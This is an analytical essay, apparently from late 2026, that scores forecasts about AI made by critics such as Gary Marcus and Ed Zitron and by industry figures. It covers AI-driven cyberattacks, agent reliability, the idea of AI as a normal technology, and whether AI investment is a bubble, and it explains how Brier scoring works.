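Nolan (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was concerned Mythos would make large AI-driven attacks more likely in 2026. By late September, software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the number companies were finding.

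Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, which partly supports the prediction. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the attackers were using widely available software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attacks overall may not have risen as much, because some criminals may only have changed their tools.

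Anthropic had also predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread. The AI Security Institute found that the gap between open models and the leading models on security tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. But that comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and the institute cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jump.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers eventually, after a difficult transition. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. Both could be right. A model that finds thousands of new flaws lets software companies fix them, but it does little for an organisation that has not installed last year's updates. The attacks the NCSC described in November relied on old weaknesses.

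## How the critics' and the enthusiasts' forecasts turned out

In April 2026, Anthropic predicted more AI-driven attacks, and it took seven months for even partial support to appear. Many other AI forecasts are harder to judge because they lack a date, a measure or a probability. Of those that can be checked, the critics did best when they predicted that AI would stay unreliable and worst when they predicted that it would stop improving. Enthusiasts were right to expect fast progress, but they expected it to change ordinary work much sooner than it did. It is still unclear whether the money spent on AI will earn a return.

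### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored if it specifies an observable event, a date and a probability, and if the forecaster commits to it before the outcome is known. "AI is a bubble" is too vague to score, but "There is a 70 per cent chance that the Nasdaq 100 share index will end 2026 lower than it began" is specific enough. Anyone who compiles a record later needs a rule for choosing forecasts that doesn't depend on how they turned out, or the record will be selective.

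The usual measure is the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues adapted to test agents' confidence. In its original form, lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Stated probability | Cost if right | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
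| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an event has a 60 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.24, and one who says 99 per cent can expect 0.39, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores higher than that would have done better to give the same answer every time.

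A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so the best comparison is with other people who answered the same ones. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. If the predictions were bold, that 48 per cent hit rate could be a better record than 95 per cent on easy questions.

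### Gary Marcus

In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), Gary Marcus wrote that generative AI was rumoured to bring in only hundreds of millions of dollars, while investors were paying prices based on trillion-dollar markets. He said revenue could grow a thousandfold, but called that speculative. He thought OpenAI could struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation, and that the bubble "could easily burst" if nobody solved hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

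By the end of March 2026, OpenAI was reporting revenue of $2 billion a month and had raised another $122 billion, over four times the valuation Marcus had doubted, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). Marcus had expected programmers to keep using the tools but thought coding was far too small a market. The Argument estimates that American companies spend about $250 billion a year on salaries for software engineers and testers, so a tool that helps them can earn a lot.

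Marcus was right that hallucination would persist, and AI revenue is still well short of the trillion dollars a year he thought unlikely unless hallucination was fixed. But he underestimated how much customers would pay for a tool that makes errors. His essay can't be given a Brier score because nearly every forecast in it is hedged with "might" or "could".

Marcus's predictions for 2025 were firmer. By his own count, 16 of the 17 that he made with "high confidence" came true. If high confidence means 90 per cent, that is a Brier score of about 0.06, which is excellent. But self-grading can go badly wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu writes that fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu got 7 per cent when he checked the same predictions.

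Some of the forecasts Marcus lists were clearly correct. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not arrive in 2025, though Elon Musk and others had predicted it would. GPT-5 still made things up, and agents were still unreliable, as Rabanser and colleagues also found.

Other items depend on who is judging. Marcus wrote that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $129 billion in 2025, but mostly from older businesses, so whether he was right depends on what counts as an AI company. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. This is a claim about opinion, so it could be true even though METR's task lengths were growing faster than before. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of hard tasks for AI, and Marcus reported that no system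 had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". Since he was unsure of the result himself, an independent judge is needed to settle it.

Marcus was weakest at predicting what would happen next. After GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, he wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that it was "safe to say that LLMs won't lead the way" to AGI, and that some people were wondering about a new "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. Fifteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus had not predicted a winter himself, but anyone who relied on the essay to plan for 2026 would have been badly unprepared. His older claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI still stands, because companies have also improved their models in other ways.

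He has since made predictions for 2026, most of which can now be compared with events.

| Marcus's prediction for 2026 | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Probably right for 2026. Models still do far worse at operating a computer by sight than at software or mathematics |
| Home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Hard to score without a number for "very little" |
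| More work on alternatives to pure language models | Too vague to score |
| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Doubtful. Investment kept growing in 2026, and the sharpest market falls came in November |
| AI will be an issue in the American midterm elections | Supported. Doubts about data centre policy after the vote helped to sink Taiwan's share index |

Marcus admitted that few people would still dispute the first prediction, so he deserves less credit for it than for the 2025 version. He also sensibly predicted that his 2026 predictions would be less accurate than his 2025 ones.

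### Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter that had more than 80,000 subscribers when Wired profiled him (Tsai, 2026, *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*). He told an interviewer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that he was shocked by a June 2024 report estimating that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. When he looked at other AI companies, he said, he "saw loss, loss, loss after loss".

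Zitron's claims are bolder than Marcus's and often easier to check. The first four in the table come from Luu's review, two of them taken from Tsai's quotations of it, and the last comes from The Argument.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini reached 750 million |
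| Cursor, which makes a code editor, would sell cheaply, and even $10 billion was implausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble would burst "No later than Q2 2026" | It had not burst by then |
| Generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" (summer 2024) | Models improved greatly, and the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell to about a thousandth |

Luu objects to the reasoning as much as the results. Zitron claimed that Meta was adding AI to its products out of desperation, and he cited an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Most other estimates showed growth, and even a real loss of users would not have shown desperation, since Meta's profits were rising quickly.

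Luu started the review after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. He thought its author might have picked the worst examples, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. He then read or skimmed the original posts, and discarded claims that nobody could disprove or that were almost certain to be true.

In one discarded prediction, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The Reddit post reported this as a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years and counted it as wrong. Luu accepts that the prediction came true but considers it close to meaningless, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

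Predictions of near-certain events can hide a bad record. A forecaster who makes five bold claims at 99 per cent confidence and gets them all wrong has a Brier score of 0.98. If he adds 95 correct forecasts of practically certain events, his score improves to about 0.05, although his bold claims are no more trustworthy than before.

The review has limits. ChatGPT's list of predictions was not a random sample, and Luu worked alone, writes with open contempt for Zitron and thinks his own post almost certainly contains several errors. He has already corrected one, about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant. Zitron also gave no probabilities, so Luu inferred them from his language and rated some at above 99.9999 per cent. If Zitron's outrage is a style and he privately meant 70 per cent, each miss would carry a penalty of 0.49 instead of nearly 1. Several of the predictions would also fail together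 if AI kept improving and attracting customers, so the list partly counts one large mistake several times. The claims in the table were still wrong, however confident Zitron was in them.

Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot since 2024, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026). In *Premium: Bursting Bubbles*, from 20 November 2026, Zitron complained that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He wrote that the bubble had not burst yet but clearly would.

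The complaint is fair when the forecaster warned of a crash without giving a date. It doesn't excuse "No later than Q2 2026", and it doesn't defend claims that the models had stopped improving, because a later crash can't undo improvements that have already happened. Luu quotes an earlier passage in which Zitron decided that it "isn’t super useful to attach things to time". Leaving out dates protects a forecaster from being proved wrong because readers have no way to check the forecast.

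### The year of the agent

Enthusiasts have missed deadlines too. Marcus's 2023 essay reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AGI in two to three years, or by 2026 at the latest. Marcus defines AGI as a system as smart and resourceful as a person, and by that definition the forecast was too early. Amodei may have had a lower standard in mind, which is one reason a forecast of AGI should include a test for whether it has arrived as well as a date.

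At the start of 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil of OpenAI predicted that ChatGPT would begin doing real-world tasks, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

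A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Agents had become very good at programming, and companies had expected that skill to carry over to other work, but it mostly hadn't. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, admitted that the industry had overpredicted and suggested calling this the "Decade of the Agent" instead.

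Altman forecast that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output. Coding agents arguably did join the workforce that year, if that means doing part of a programmer's job. The evidence is against a material change in output, since nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed that winter reported no effect on productivity over three years. Altman's "may" makes his forecast as hard to score as Marcus's "might" does. If it meant 60 per cent confidence, the miss would give him a Brier score of 0.36, but few people who read about the coming year of the agent would have guessed that he saw a 40 per cent chance of failure.

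Newport went too far in the other direction when he wrote that we don't know how to build digital employees. He also reported Marcus's opinion that language models would never deliver on such promises. A few months later, an agent in the first CRUX test filled in Apple's forms and got an app into the App Store with little help. The agent was far from a digital employee, but it did the kind of paperwork Weil had promised, about a year later than he had predicted.

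The results look different for each kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Critics | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Wrong that models could do little more than in 2024 | Wrong about AGI by 2025, but right to expect large gains |
| Reliability | Right about errors and unreliable agents in 2025 | Wrong that agents would soon work like employees |
| Continued progress | Wrong that it was ending | Right |
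| Finance | Wrong about a crash by mid-2026 | Right about growth in users and revenue, with the return on investment unknown |

A critic's good record on reliability is therefore a poor reason to trust the same critic on progress. Similarly, an AI company's accurate forecast of what its next model can do is little help in predicting when customers will reorganise their work around it.

### AI as a normal technology

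In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected roughly this combination of fast progress and slow change in workplaces. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet did, with large effects over decades.

They separate inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which includes changing organisations to suit them. Invention can be very fast. Adoption takes longer because staff have to learn, managers have to redesign jobs, and hospitals or banks need evidence that a system is safe. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

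The two researchers also argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability will produce sudden effects across the economy. If they are right, the critics and enthusiasts who argue over when AGI will arrive are giving that date too much importance.

In 2026 they applied the theory to particular occupations and industries. A February essay with Justin Curl argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. In a lawsuit, for example, both sides can use AI to write more documents, so each may have more to answer. In June they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. The workplace data fit the first half of that claim, since the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied wrote far more code, but the amount of software they published grew much less. In July Narayanan and Akash Kapur warned that the AI industry's business customers could become locked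 in to their suppliers.

One objection is that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. The Argument reports that more than half of Americans use chatbots at least weekly and about 30 per cent of the 500 largest American companies have contracts with a leading AI startup. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using a chatbot is not the same as reorganising a company, and the executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for only an hour and a half a week.

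The objection that AI may speed up its own adoption is harder to answer. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an agent might learn a company's procedures, connect its old software and train its staff. Agents that could also do open-ended research would remove another slow step. The CRUX study of AI research suggests that agents couldn't do such research in the summer of 2026, but by METR's measure, the length of tasks they can complete has been doubling every few months, so that evidence may soon be out of date.

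The theory is also more convincing about productivity than about security, because harm may spread faster than benefits. A criminal can use AI without the approval a hospital needs, and can use it to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted AI.

The forecast that AI's effects will take decades is also difficult to test, because their absence after three years doesn't count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor summarised a 2024 essay as "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That can't be scored either because, like Zitron's predicted crash, it has no date. The "and won't" claim about software engineers is bold, and it would be more useful with a figure, such as how many of them will be in work in 2030.

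### Is the investment a bubble?

Zitron's current case rests on what technology companies have promised to spend. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, from 1 December 2026, he cites a Federal Reserve report that the largest companies have more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments. About $1 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun, and most of the rest is for contracts in which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. He also cites $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, $435 billion of which it can't cancel, and $718 billion that OpenAI is due to pay Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

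Zitron's total of about $4.6 trillion is not an estimate of possible losses, because it can count the same computers twice. If a cloud company leases a data centre to rent it to OpenAI, the total includes both the lease and OpenAI's promise to pay. His stronger point is that so much depends on two customers. If OpenAI couldn't pay, the cloud company would still owe the rent on the data centre.

Zitron cites estimates that Microsoft earned around $34 billion from AI in the year to June 2026, and that $24.1 billion of this came from OpenAI, which was still spending more than it earned. Microsoft invested about $115 billion in the same year, mostly in computing for AI. This investment is not directly comparable with one year's revenue because the equipment lasts longer than a year. If the equipment lasts five years and Microsoft keeps half of its AI revenue after running costs, it would need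 $46 billion a year in AI revenue to recover the $115 billion. If the equipment were out of date after three years, it would need about $77 billion a year.

On these assumptions, $34 billion is too little, but the figure is growing. Zitron denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating dramatically, yet he reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter the year before. Whether the growth is healthy depends on how much of that money came from OpenAI's customers and how much from its investors.

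The Argument cites better evidence for a cautious view, an Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5's costs and revenue. Epoch AI found that OpenAI made money on serving the model to customers, but not enough to recover its full development cost before a newer model replaced it. A company can keep developing models at a loss only while investors believe that a later one will pay for itself, and competition makes it hard to slow down. A reader quoted by Tsai adds that heavy users may switch to cheaper open models, which would hold prices down.

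Zitron rarely makes this argument because he has come to doubt the revenue figures. According to *The Argument*, he claimed in 2024 that companies weren't using AI, then suggested in 2026 that AI companies may be inflating their sales. He admitted he had no proof that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue. He told Vanity Fair that without the financial excess, language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting combined monthly revenue equivalent to more than $50 billion a year.

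Investors also had doubts in the second half of 2026. Chip companies' shares fell sharply in July over whether AI spending would justify their prices (The Irish Times' *Chipmaker rout delivers dose of reality in markets*, 2026). In October Meta's shares fell after its results, which an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) took as a sign of nervousness about its AI plans. Taiwan's main index, which depends heavily on chipmakers, then fell by a record 3,738 points (The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?*, 2026), though the same fall in points is a smaller percentage when an index is high. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell by more than 4 per cent in a slide that had lasted for weeks (The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026).

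Others besides Zitron expected something like this. At the start of the year, a contributor to Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* who usually disagrees with him called a crash highly likely. In CivAI's *2026 Predictions*, Andrew Yoon forecast a market correction in 2026 that would slow the building of data centres without stopping progress in AI. His forecast fits events best so far, since the Nasdaq's fall came five days after the release of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
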